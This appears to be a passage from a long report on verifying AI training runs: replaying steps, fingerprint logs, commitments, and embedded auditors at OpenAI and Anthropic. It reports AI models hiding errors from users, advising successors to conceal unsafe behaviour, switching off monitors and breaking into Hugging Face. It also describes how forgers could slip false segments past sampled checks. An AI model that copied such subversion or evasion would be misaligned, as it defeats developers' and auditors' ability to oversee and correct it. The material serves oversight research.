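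To convince a sceptical verifier, the trainer must also have fixed the document order before it could query the model. Otherwise the trainer could take any model, sort documents by how well that model predicts them and present the result as its training order. A public commitment to the data and the random seed before the first training step prevents this. The trainer could also disclose only the documents that fit its record, so the verifier should select them at random or require every document from a named source.

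A positive result shows that one model descends from another, but it cannot identify the exact version. If an auditor certified the invented run's model and the provider then fine-tuned it on undisclosed data before offering it to customers, the altered model would still pass. The test would, however, catch a provider that had substituted an unrelated model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to recognise a model from its text alone, without querying it. One method counted phrases the text shared with different parts of the training data, and needed several hundred thousand tokens of output. Another needed only a few hundred tokens, but required repeating the last part of training on reshuffled data for comparison.

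### What outsiders have checked for themselves

If a trainer publishes only the final weights, outsiders can probe the model for passages they already have, but they have no list of the training data to test it against. Publishing the data in order lets them test for training order. If the trainer also publishes intermediate checkpoints, anyone can calculate the loss curve, the distances between checkpoints, the memorisation peaks and the estimate of skipped data.

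Forward passes need only the weights, so the invented run's trainer could leave out the optimizer state and publish 140 GB per checkpoint, or 140 TB in all. Fewer checkpoints may be enough. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Choi and colleagues found that λ stayed at about 5 per cent for honest segments when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. At that spacing, the invented run would have 200 checkpoints totalling 28 TB. To test a single segment, an outsider would need two checkpoints, a sample of the data and at most a few hundred chip-hours, which a university could afford.

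Such checks have already found an apparent error in a public record. EleutherAI trained one series of Pythia models on a text collection called the Pile and another on a version with duplicates removed, each in its own random order. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped belongs to the second series, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that it was trained on the original Pile. Evidence this strong would arise by chance with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. A mix-up of files or a deliberate false claim would explain the mismatch equally well. Hashes and signatures would not have exposed the error, which may have affected the results of studies on how training works, since they commonly use this model.

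The order of the training data isn't always easy to recover, even when a model is published openly. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping to reconstruct OLMo's training data. A trainer that wants outsiders to run these tests should therefore publish the final batch order as well as the files and the code that shuffled them.

None of these tests supports integrity, timing or single history. They differ in how much support they give to the other three premises.

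| Test | Correspondence | Completeness | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation peaks and λ | Good evidence that the network trained on most of each segment's declared data at about the declared time; no assurance about a single document | None | None |
| Loss curve calculated from checkpoints | Weak; exposes only crude forgeries | Very weak | None |
| Distance between checkpoints | Weak; exposes abrupt joins | Some, against large additions to a few segments | None |
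| Training order in the finished model | Good evidence that the model, or an ancestor, learned from the disclosed documents in the declared order | None | Good evidence of descent from the recorded run; none that the released file is the last checkpoint |

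## Replaying sampled steps while the run is still going on

Forward passes can show that a network learned from a text, but not that the declared data alone turned one checkpoint into the next. Testing that requires repeating the training steps. Repeating a step takes only the weights, the optimizer's state, the batch and the program, all of which are available during the run, along with the same chips and software. A year later, the trainer may have deleted the checkpoints and the data, replaced the chips and updated the drivers.

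Rounding is also less of a problem, because a replay starts from the saved state and can drift for only a few steps.

### From saved checkpoints to logged rounding

These methods build on proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the batches used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. Later designs try to fix two weaknesses. The first is that frequent checkpoints take up a lot of space. Srivastava and colleagues calculate 2.78 GB per step for GPT-2, a model with only 117 million parameters. The second is that the verifier has to accept some difference in the weights because of rounding, which could let a forged record pass.

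In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for tolerance by making the weights match exactly on different chips. In their scheme, the trainer computes in a longer number format than the model needs and rounds each layer's output to the shorter one. Results from two chips that differ in the last digits usually still round to the same value, except near a halfway point. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one chip would become 2, while 2.5001 on another would become 3. So the trainer logs the direction of rounding for values near a halfway point, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

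This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for GPT-2 and for a 23-million-parameter image model. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step, and training took 20 to 40 per cent longer. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody knew in advance which values would need correcting.

The scheme is "optimistic", meaning that everyone accepts the model unless a verifier challenges it. The challenger then has to retrain the whole model. A verifier who replays a random sample of steps does far less computation, but may miss the false part.

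### What a sample catches

If k of N segments are false and the verifier replays n of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. In the invented run, N is 1,000. If ten segments are false and 100 are replayed, the replays miss the first false segment with probability 900/1,000. If they miss the first, they miss the second with probability 899/999, and so on. They miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

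| Segments replayed | Chip-hours | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56,000 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 560,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.7 million | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The table is based on the assumption that a replay always exposes a false segment. Sampling works well against a trainer who invents a tenth of the run. But if the trainer needs only one false segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, the chance of detecting it is only the share of the run replayed, and a cleverer way of choosing random segments can't raise it.

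Shorter segments can make false material easier to detect. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 10,000 segments, and ten false long segments become 100 false short ones. With 56,000 chip-hours, the verifier can replay 100 short segments instead of ten long ones, which raises the chance of detection from 10 to 63 per cent. But if the false material fits into one step, only one short segment is false, and the chance of detection is still just the share of segments replayed, 1 per cent. The trainer also has to save 1 TB every eight minutes and store 10 PB in total.

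The shortest possible segment is a single step. A million full checkpoints would take up an exabyte, so checking single steps requires something much smaller than a checkpoint.

### A fingerprint at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma replace the checkpoint with a fingerprint. Before the run, the trainer marks the part of its code that performs one training step. The system compiles that code into a self-contained program, measures its size and records its hash. The size matters because a program containing a hidden corpus could train on text that isn't in the declared batches.

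Each step then goes as follows:

1. The system records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and two hashes of the batch.
2. The machines carry out the step, and the system records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. A protected program derives a random number from the record so far, including the results of the step. In the tests, this number selected 1 per cent of steps for replay.
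4. For a selected step, the system recovers the old weights by subtracting the update, fetches a copy of the old optimizer state and runs the recorded program again. It compares the fingerprints, the full optimizer state and one weight chosen at random.
5. The program signs the entry, which includes the hash of the previous one, and then replaces its signing key. A key stolen later cannot sign earlier steps.

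To make the fingerprint, the system multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. If the narrow matrix has only one column, each row of weights is reduced to one weighted sum. Changing one weight always changes the sum, but someone could change two weights so that the effects cancel. With 82 such sums for a row of 8,192 weights, a forger has to change at least 83 weights in that row to keep every sum the same.

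One of the two batch hashes commits the trainer to the whole batch. The other is a *rolling hash*, a quick calculation repeated for every stretch of text of a set length, wherever it begins. The novelist could use it to search for any long enough passage of her book without knowing how the trainer had split the text, though one altered word would still prevent a match for every stretch that contains it.

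The verifier checks the signatures, the links between steps, the selection of steps to replay and the recorded results of those replays. It also compares the final checkpoint with its fingerprint. It does no training itself. Liu and Sharma ran these checks on one processor core, and memory use stayed constant as the record grew.

They tested the system on pretraining runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100 chips, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. If training time also rose by 19 per cent in the invented run, that would add 1.1 million chip-hours, of which the replays would account for only about 56,000. For a 100-million-parameter model, most of the overhead came from copying the optimizer's state and writing the record.

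Liu and Sharma prove that a verifier accepts a record with k false steps with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the chance of missing a single false step. If the false steps change the optimizer's state, as training on undeclared text normally would, ε is 0.99. A record with one false step then has at most a 99 per cent chance of being accepted, and a record with 300 has at most a 5 per cent chance.

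The limit is much weaker for a trainer who leaves the optimizer's state intact and changes a few weights while preserving the fingerprint. A replay then catches the change only if the one weight chosen at random is false. If 83 of 70 billion weights are false, the chance of catching them in any one step is about one in 80 billion. The theorem has to cover this case, so its general guarantee is nearly worthless for a large model. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic.

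The experiments are more reassuring. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's predictions on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint or its ordinary behaviour, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. This was one kind of attack on a small model, so I would not assume the result holds for a determined forger with a large one.

All of this depends on the protected program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma *obfuscate* it, scrambling its code so that the person running it cannot easily extract its keys or imitate it. Their proof also allows a cryptographic proof of the program's execution in place of obfuscation, but that would be slower. They had no full professional security audit. They gave an AI model, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and eight hours to produce a convincing false record, and it failed. The obfuscated program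 is the weakest part of the design when the trainer is a large laboratory, which has more time than that and complete control of the hardware.

### Commit first, draw later, delete the rest

SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues' system for scientific workflows, has another scientist do the replay. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves each segment's starting state, batch order and final weights. After each *epoch*, a full pass through the data, the trainer computes one Merkle root over all these items and posts it to a shared ledger. A public random value, generated only after the root is posted, then determines which segments the other scientist replays. The trainer deletes the saved data for all other segments.

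Because the trainer never stored more than one epoch plus the selected segments, its peak storage fell to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would require. A large language model may be trained for only one epoch, so its trainer would need a different interval. With one root per day, the invented run would have about 17 segments awaiting selection at a time.

If the verifier promises ten replays and reveals them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the tenth that it can fabricate the remaining records. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't predict future draws from past ones. Their protocol also doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, which would let a trainer present segments from one run and the final model of another. The fields for starting and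 final checkpoints in the invented run's chain would prevent this.

The tests used only very small networks. Forgers who had skipped a tenth of the training went undetected through ten replays in 31 to 49 per cent of runs, depending on the type of network, while the formula predicts at most 35 per cent. The team drew the segments at the start of each run and did not build the ledger, so nobody has yet tested the full sequence of committing, drawing and deleting.

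### Two designs for rented computers

Companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model can't see what the provider's machines do. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the provider to commit to checkpoints at regular intervals. Intervals are then selected at random for a committee to replay, and the provider loses a deposit if most members reject the result. Su, Yao and colleagues calculate that a million-step run with intervals of 2,000 steps, a committee of five and 5 per cent of intervals selected would take 14.3 per cent more computation than unverified training. That figure comes from fine-tuning a 25-million-parameter part of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Selecting only 1 per cent of intervals would take less computation, but the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable would rise from about $490 to $2,440. The design requires an honest majority on the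 committee and doesn't keep the data private during an audit.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the customer never sees the weights. The provider records the values that pass between groups of layers and, every few steps, the weights and optimizer state. The customer can then select a *block*, a few layers over a few steps, and a protected area of an ordinary processor at the provider recomputes it and reports only the verdict. Recording slowed the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11 to 28 per cent and took up 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks reduced the slowdown and the space needed, but each one took longer to check, up to two minutes. AFTUNE needs trustworthy hardware that can hold one block, whereas the method of Su and colleagues needs a committee that can run the whole training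 step.

Jin and colleagues prefer to select blocks after training ends, because a provider who watches the checks during a run may learn which parts the customer tends to skip. The provider still has to send its commitments during training. If a trainer wants to delete checkpoints as it goes, the blocks can't be selected afterward, and independent random draws are the better protection.

### How close is close enough

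Liu and Sharma largely avoid rounding differences by replaying the same compiled program on the same machines moments later. An outside verifier with other chips has to decide how much difference to accept. SciCheck divides the error by the distance that the weights moved:

error = (distance from replayed weights to committed weights) ÷ (distance from starting weights to replayed weights)

The error in a replay is the distance between its result and the committed result, as a percentage of how far the weights moved. If the weights moved by 1.00 and the replay ended 0.02 from the committed result, the error is 2 per cent. A forger who commits the same weights as both the start and the end gets an error of 100 per cent. The verifier accepts a segment if its error is within a limit, set at ten times the largest error in replays of the verifier's own honest run. For one type of image network,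 that limit ranged from 5 to 84 per cent. In one case, a forger stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed because its error was 58 per cent and the limit was 65 per cent.

Su and colleagues argue that a single distance between weights hides tampering concentrated in a few places. They instead compare *gradients*, the directions in which each weight should move, at the replayed and the committed weights. They use honest replays on ten types of chip to set how large the differences may be at each of many percentiles. In one test, a dishonest provider pushed a model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen examples, as hard as each check allowed. With intervals of 2,000 steps on Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded every time against a distance check and never against the gradient check. However, Su and colleagues designed both the gradient check and the attack, and they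 exclude attacks on the optimizer's state.

Longer segments make the choice harder because rounding errors accumulate. Jin and colleagues found that errors grew with the number of layers and the number of steps in a block.

Tight limits cause false alarms. Before Su and colleagues widened their limits threefold, the worst false-alarm rate for honest steps was 0.43 per cent. At that rate, a verifier replaying 100 honest segments would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to a second replay, preferably on the trainer's type of chip, before anyone accuses the trainer.

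### After the checkpoints are gone

Most later readers will have to rely on the verdict of whoever did the replaying. They can recompute the random selection from the commitments and the public random value, but they cannot choose new segments to replay. They can replay the selected segments if the trainer kept them and suitable chips and software exist.

Once checkpoints are deleted, some later disputes about the training data can't be settled. The engineer who leaves the company in 2028 takes batch 412,300, which belongs to segment 413. If the verifier replayed a tenth of the run, there is a 90 per cent chance that the checkpoints on either side of that segment no longer exist. Without them, if her batch's hash differs from the committed one, nobody can train on both versions to find out which one the machines used. Keeping only the weights would still allow the forward-pass tests, but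 not faithful replay.

Keeping full checkpoints would take about 1 PB of storage. That seems a modest amount for a company that can run 4,096 chips for eight weeks, and it would make it possible to answer a new question later. Deleting the checkpoints makes more sense when segments are much shorter or the trainer fears theft of the weights.

Liu and Sharma's record survives without any checkpoints, but its value depends on signatures from the obfuscated program. If someone broke the program in 2029, they might be able to forge a complete record for a run that never happened. Entries timestamped in a public log during the original run would still be harder to forge.

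### The distance to large runs

The invented run's model has 35 times as many parameters as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. They measured that model's overhead over 100 million tokens, about as many as the invented run processes in seven steps. With thousands of chips, an exact replay has to divide the work in the same way as the original step, and the simplest way to do that is to use the whole cluster again. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps would then pause training for about 14 hours in all, not counting the overhead of recording.

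An outside verifier that replayed 10 per cent of the run as it progressed would need about 410 chips throughout the eight weeks. It would also have to receive the data, the training code and 1 TB for each starting checkpoint. A trainer might permit the replay inside its own building, but a rival state would want it done on machines that the state could inspect.

Interruptions also matter more at this scale, because large runs restart often. Liu and Sharma's proof treats an abandoned run as a failure, since a trainer could otherwise stop after an unfavorable draw and try again. A workable rule would have to let a trainer resume after a chip breaks without letting it discard a draw.

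Liu and Sharma tested only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a verifier could replay the updates from logged answers and scores, but would still have to trust outside scores and responses. To check the answers too, the verifier would have to regenerate them with the same random numbers. Liu and Sharma say their method could extend to any self-contained update of the weights, but an update that depends on a live website is not self-contained.

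## Outside auditors who observe a run on site or remotely

An auditor who watches a training run can observe events that a verifier cannot recompute later, such as a live website's responses to the model. The auditor can also ask why the team went back to an older checkpoint, or notice that half the cluster is running something else. This evidence mainly helps show whether the records match what happened and whether they are complete, which hashes and signatures cannot establish.

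### What a person with a desk at the company can add

Suppose an auditor works at the invented run's trainer for all eight weeks and can see the team's systems.

| What the auditor does | What this adds to the record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the software write entry 500 and hashes the checkpoint herself | Evidence that this entry is true | The other 999 entries |
| Names a segment for replay without warning | A sample that the trainer could not prepare for | False segments outside the sample |
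| Keeps sealed copies of checkpoints and data | A chance to replay them after the trainer has deleted its own | Whether the copies were genuine when she received them |
| Signs entries with her own key, alongside the trainer | A history that the trainer cannot rewrite without her | Whether the entries she signed were true |
| Questions staff | Leads to events that nobody recorded | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |
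| Compares the cluster's job list with the record | Evidence of unrecorded work | Work on machines she has never heard of |

Sealed copies would settle some of the disputes that arise once a trainer deletes its checkpoints. A trainer won't readily give an outsider files that a competitor would want to steal, but it can encrypt each copy and keep the key while the auditor keeps the disk. This prevents the auditor from reading the weights and the trainer from replacing the copy. If the trainer later refuses to supply the key, the auditor can report the refusal. The checkpoints at the start and end of 50 segments come to 100 TB, which fits on about five large hard disks.

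An auditor's signing key is more useful for signing statements about things she has checked, such as "I chose segment 413 at 14:05, and the replay ended within the agreed limit", than for signing every log entry. The invented run produces an entry every 83 minutes, day and night, so she would have to let a program sign for her, and her signature would then mean no more than a log cosigner's.

### Seen, read or relayed

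An auditor might report that the team did not change the scoring program during reinforcement learning. This could be based on direct observation, if she hashed the running program at 20 unannounced moments and got the same value each time. It could be based on inspection of records, if she read the team's change log and found no changes to the program. Or she could be relaying an attestation from a manager. A reader can't tell from the statement alone which of these it is based on.

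The 20 hashes don't depend on the manager's honesty, but they cover only 20 moments of the run. The trainer wrote the change log, which covers the whole run. The manager's statement is the company's word, and printing it in an independent report adds no evidence. Printing it does put a named person on record, which may matter to a court or regulator if the statement is false. A careful report would label each finding with the kind of evidence behind it.

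Until recently, outside testers rarely had any of this evidence, because companies let them query a model but not examine its training run. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

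Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers such tests too late and too narrow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

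### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
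|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour, talks with researchers |
| METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Relevant checkpoints of that run, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
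| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training runs | Access for its researchers to analyse model internals with Goodfire's own platform |

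Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run and also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Most of this work consists of inspecting records. Transluce will read transcripts of earlier runs, and METR will sample the checkpoints and logs of one run. Goodfire comes closest to watching training as it happens, but it also seems to be the least independent of the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's researchers as analysing models during training runs. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for that work, and Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

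Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on daily conditions. OpenAI approves each person in advance and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It supplies the devices and workspace and covers computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce may ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

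Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The public has no other way to learn about those models, so this is a large omission. The committee will receive the complete version.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

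The terms, however, bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose a researcher mentions over lunch that the team abandoned a branch in March because the model had started switching off its monitor. If the run has a hash chain with an entry for that branch, Apollo can find the entry, test the checkpoint and publish without an attestation. If nobody recorded the branch, the remark may be the only evidence, and publishing it depends on OpenAI. The rule therefore most restricts what auditors can publish about gaps in the record, which are what they most need staff to tell them about. The rule has some justification, because people misremember and a company should be able to correct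 a mistaken remark, but printing the company's reply next to the remark would also allow that.

### Testing one claim: "training did not incentivize subversion"

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make to continue safely. Of these, the claim that training did not incentivize subversion depends most directly on records of the run. *Subversion* here means a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under its developers' control.

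OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The final model may give no sign of what training rewarded. Apollo's post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* describes how this could happen. A model that is starting to game its training probably has to work out how to do so in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. With practice it may need to write less, so an intermediate checkpoint could reveal gaming that is no longer visible in the final one. The post estimates a somewhat above 50 per cent chance that scheming is detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards, and stresses that this estimate is uncertain.

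To see which records a test requires, suppose a reinforcement learning task asks the model to make a server faster. The model makes eight attempts. Two of them switch off a program that monitors the model, which does speed up the server. The scoring program measures only speed, so it gives those two attempts 1 point each. Of the six honest attempts, three get 1 point and three get 0. In one common method, the optimizer makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its score minus the group's average. The average is 5/8, or 0.625, so

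push on each subversive attempt = 1 − 0.625 = +0.375

Training has made subversion more likely, although nobody meant to reward it. The result would be different under other rules:

- A filter that gives the two attempts 0 points lowers the average to 0.375, and the push becomes −0.375, which discourages subversion.
- A filter that deletes the two attempts before the update removes any direct push.
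- If all eight attempts had scored 1, the push would be zero, even though the subversive ones received full marks.

An auditor who sees only the flagged attempts and their scores can't distinguish these cases. To do so, she needs the whole group of attempts, the scoring program and the filtering rule, and she needs considerably more to check the claim as a whole.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
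|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints that the auditor can query | Did a tendency to subvert appear and later vanish from view? |
| Fine-tuning data, including answers written by older models | Did examples teach subversion directly? |
| Practice environments and scoring programs | Does any task pay better if the model evades a control? |
| Transcripts with reasoning, scores and groups | Did subversive attempts score above average in practice? |
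| Settings and filtering rules | What did each score do to the weights? |
| Log of interventions | What did staff notice, and what did they change in response? |
| Monitoring records | Which incidents did the developer already know about? |

Apollo's agreement covers much of this. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that it includes relevant code and data sets, reinforcement learning results with rewards and available reasoning, and queries to intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

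The word "relevant" is the weak point, because Apollo is testing a denial, and a single undisclosed environment that rewarded subversion would make it false. A data manifest would help. If OpenAI had committed to a numbered list of all its environments before the run, Apollo could pick numbers at random and ask for those environments instead of accepting a selection. It could also see how many it had not examined.

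The intervention log needs the same kind of check. The post on training-run assessments describes the risk of a developer repeatedly noticing suspicious reasoning and responding with examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each response may be sensible, but after enough rounds the process would be hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning clean whatever it does. An auditor can count the rounds only from a log of the decisions. With a hash chain like the invented run's, the auditor could also find every return to an earlier checkpoint and check whether the log explains it.

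Data from the run also helps auditors judge tests of the finished model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, whose example is a test of whether a model resists shutdown. A good result means little if the developer trained the model to do well on that test, and only the training data can settle whether it did.

Developers are reluctant to open such records because some secrets leak more easily than others. The post separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as millions of transcripts, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an algorithm. Developers can protect the bulk material by keeping it on machines they control and limiting how much data can leave those machines. But an auditor who sees an algorithm can remember it, so developers rely on confidentiality agreements to protect that kind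 of information.

The post suggests some cautious ways to begin. An auditor could examine only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or practise on an old run. She could also send test questions for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This protects secrets best, but she can't follow up on a surprising answer and has to trust that the developer questioned the right checkpoint. If she can query the checkpoints herself, she can follow up, but she still has to trust that they are the right ones unless she can also check which weights the machine has loaded.

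### More transcripts than six people can read

Suppose a reinforcement learning run leaves 10 million transcripts. If Apollo's six people each read 50 transcripts a day and did nothing else, they would finish about 25,000 in four months. If a random sample of n transcripts contains no subversive ones, their true share is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. So even if the six found none in a random sample of 25,000, the full set could still contain about 1,200.

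METR faced this problem in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them all would have taken 24 people working eight hours a day for the six days METR had on site. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.

That makes a complete reading possible, but someone has to measure how well the AI readers do. An auditor can do this by hiding known examples among the transcripts. If the readers find 90 out of 100, they probably miss about a tenth of similar cases. They may miss a much larger share of any kind of case that nobody thought to plant. If the readers also wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the 10 million transcripts, checking those 10,000 false alarms would take the six about 33 working days.

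Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's similar arrangement at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small would use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair objection to any claim about the whole company, but it has less force against a narrow claim about one run, where six people can draw a proper random sample and state how much it could have missed.

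### Who sets the terms

Critics of OpenAI's programme accept that the four assessors are competent but object to the conditions placed on them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, calls the scopes "very narrow" and says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint might well say nothing.

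Von Arx also points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This may be the most serious restriction for checking a training record. When a team decides to drop a data source and restart, somebody probably mentions it in chat before anyone logs it, and sometimes nobody logs it. With access, an auditor could search the messages for words like "restart" or "revert" and compare the results with the record. Messages also contain personal and legal matters, so a company might reasonably limit the search to the training team's channels.

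OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, calls the access "deep" and says it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

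These replies don't answer the charge that OpenAI promised more. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement ties the programme to the White House accord that AI companies signed in September but doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

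To meet its own pledge, Anthropic had by early October named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. By 16 October it had given METR's team of six employee-level access, which on paper is more access than any of OpenAI's agreements provide.

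The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, sets out what a group of evaluators considered the minimum for credibility. More than 100 people signed it.

| Condition | What the Forum asks for | How the arrangements compare |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment; Accenture has a joint business with Anthropic |
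| Several viewpoints | More than one organisation, free to report disagreements | OpenAI has four assessors, each with a different subject |
| Transparency | Open methods and terms, direct contact with the board, and only short, narrow redactions | Transluce can reach a board committee but can't publish on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding after unwelcome findings | Transluce's announcement describes a route for disputes but no such safeguards |
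| Access | The same systems, data and spaces as senior staff who assess risks, and private talks with employees | Anthropic offers METR employee-level access; OpenAI offers selected material, and Apollo has an approved staff list |

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed this letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced terms that fall short of it. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that insisted on all five conditions might get no access, but accepting weaker terms may help make them the norm. Transluce intends to publish every refused request, which would at least let outsiders judge how the compromise worked.

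Good access also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on what the auditors find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Inspection rooms in copyright suits

Courts dealt with a similar conflict between secrecy and proof before any of these agreements. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in federal court in California agreed with the company on a protocol for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, and could not bring in phones or cameras.

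In its own suit in New York, *The New York Times* searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024 its lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one machine, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the newspapers' articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI disputed their account, saying the plaintiffs had requested a change to the machine's settings that removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

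The dispute was about the inspectors' own work, which they had stored on a machine the other side controlled. An embedded auditor who uses the company's devices runs the same risk. She could take a hash of her notes out of the building every evening so that she can detect any later change. She could also keep an encrypted copy in her own safe or with a third party in case the notes on the company's machine are lost.

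These suits can also give the novelist access without the company's consent, because a court can order a developer to open its data and can penalise it for destroying evidence. But a court acts only after somebody has sued, often long after the run, and the inspectors see only what the developer has kept. A hash published during training would let them confirm that the files they are shown are the ones the developer committed to.

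### At the office, at the data centre or at a distance

An "on-site" auditor usually sits in the office with the training team. The chips may be hundreds of miles away, and she sees the run on a screen, much as she would at home.

| Where the auditor works | What she can observe best | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's office | How the team makes decisions, what staff say, plans that never reached a log | Activity outside working hours and at other offices; whether the screen shows the real machines |
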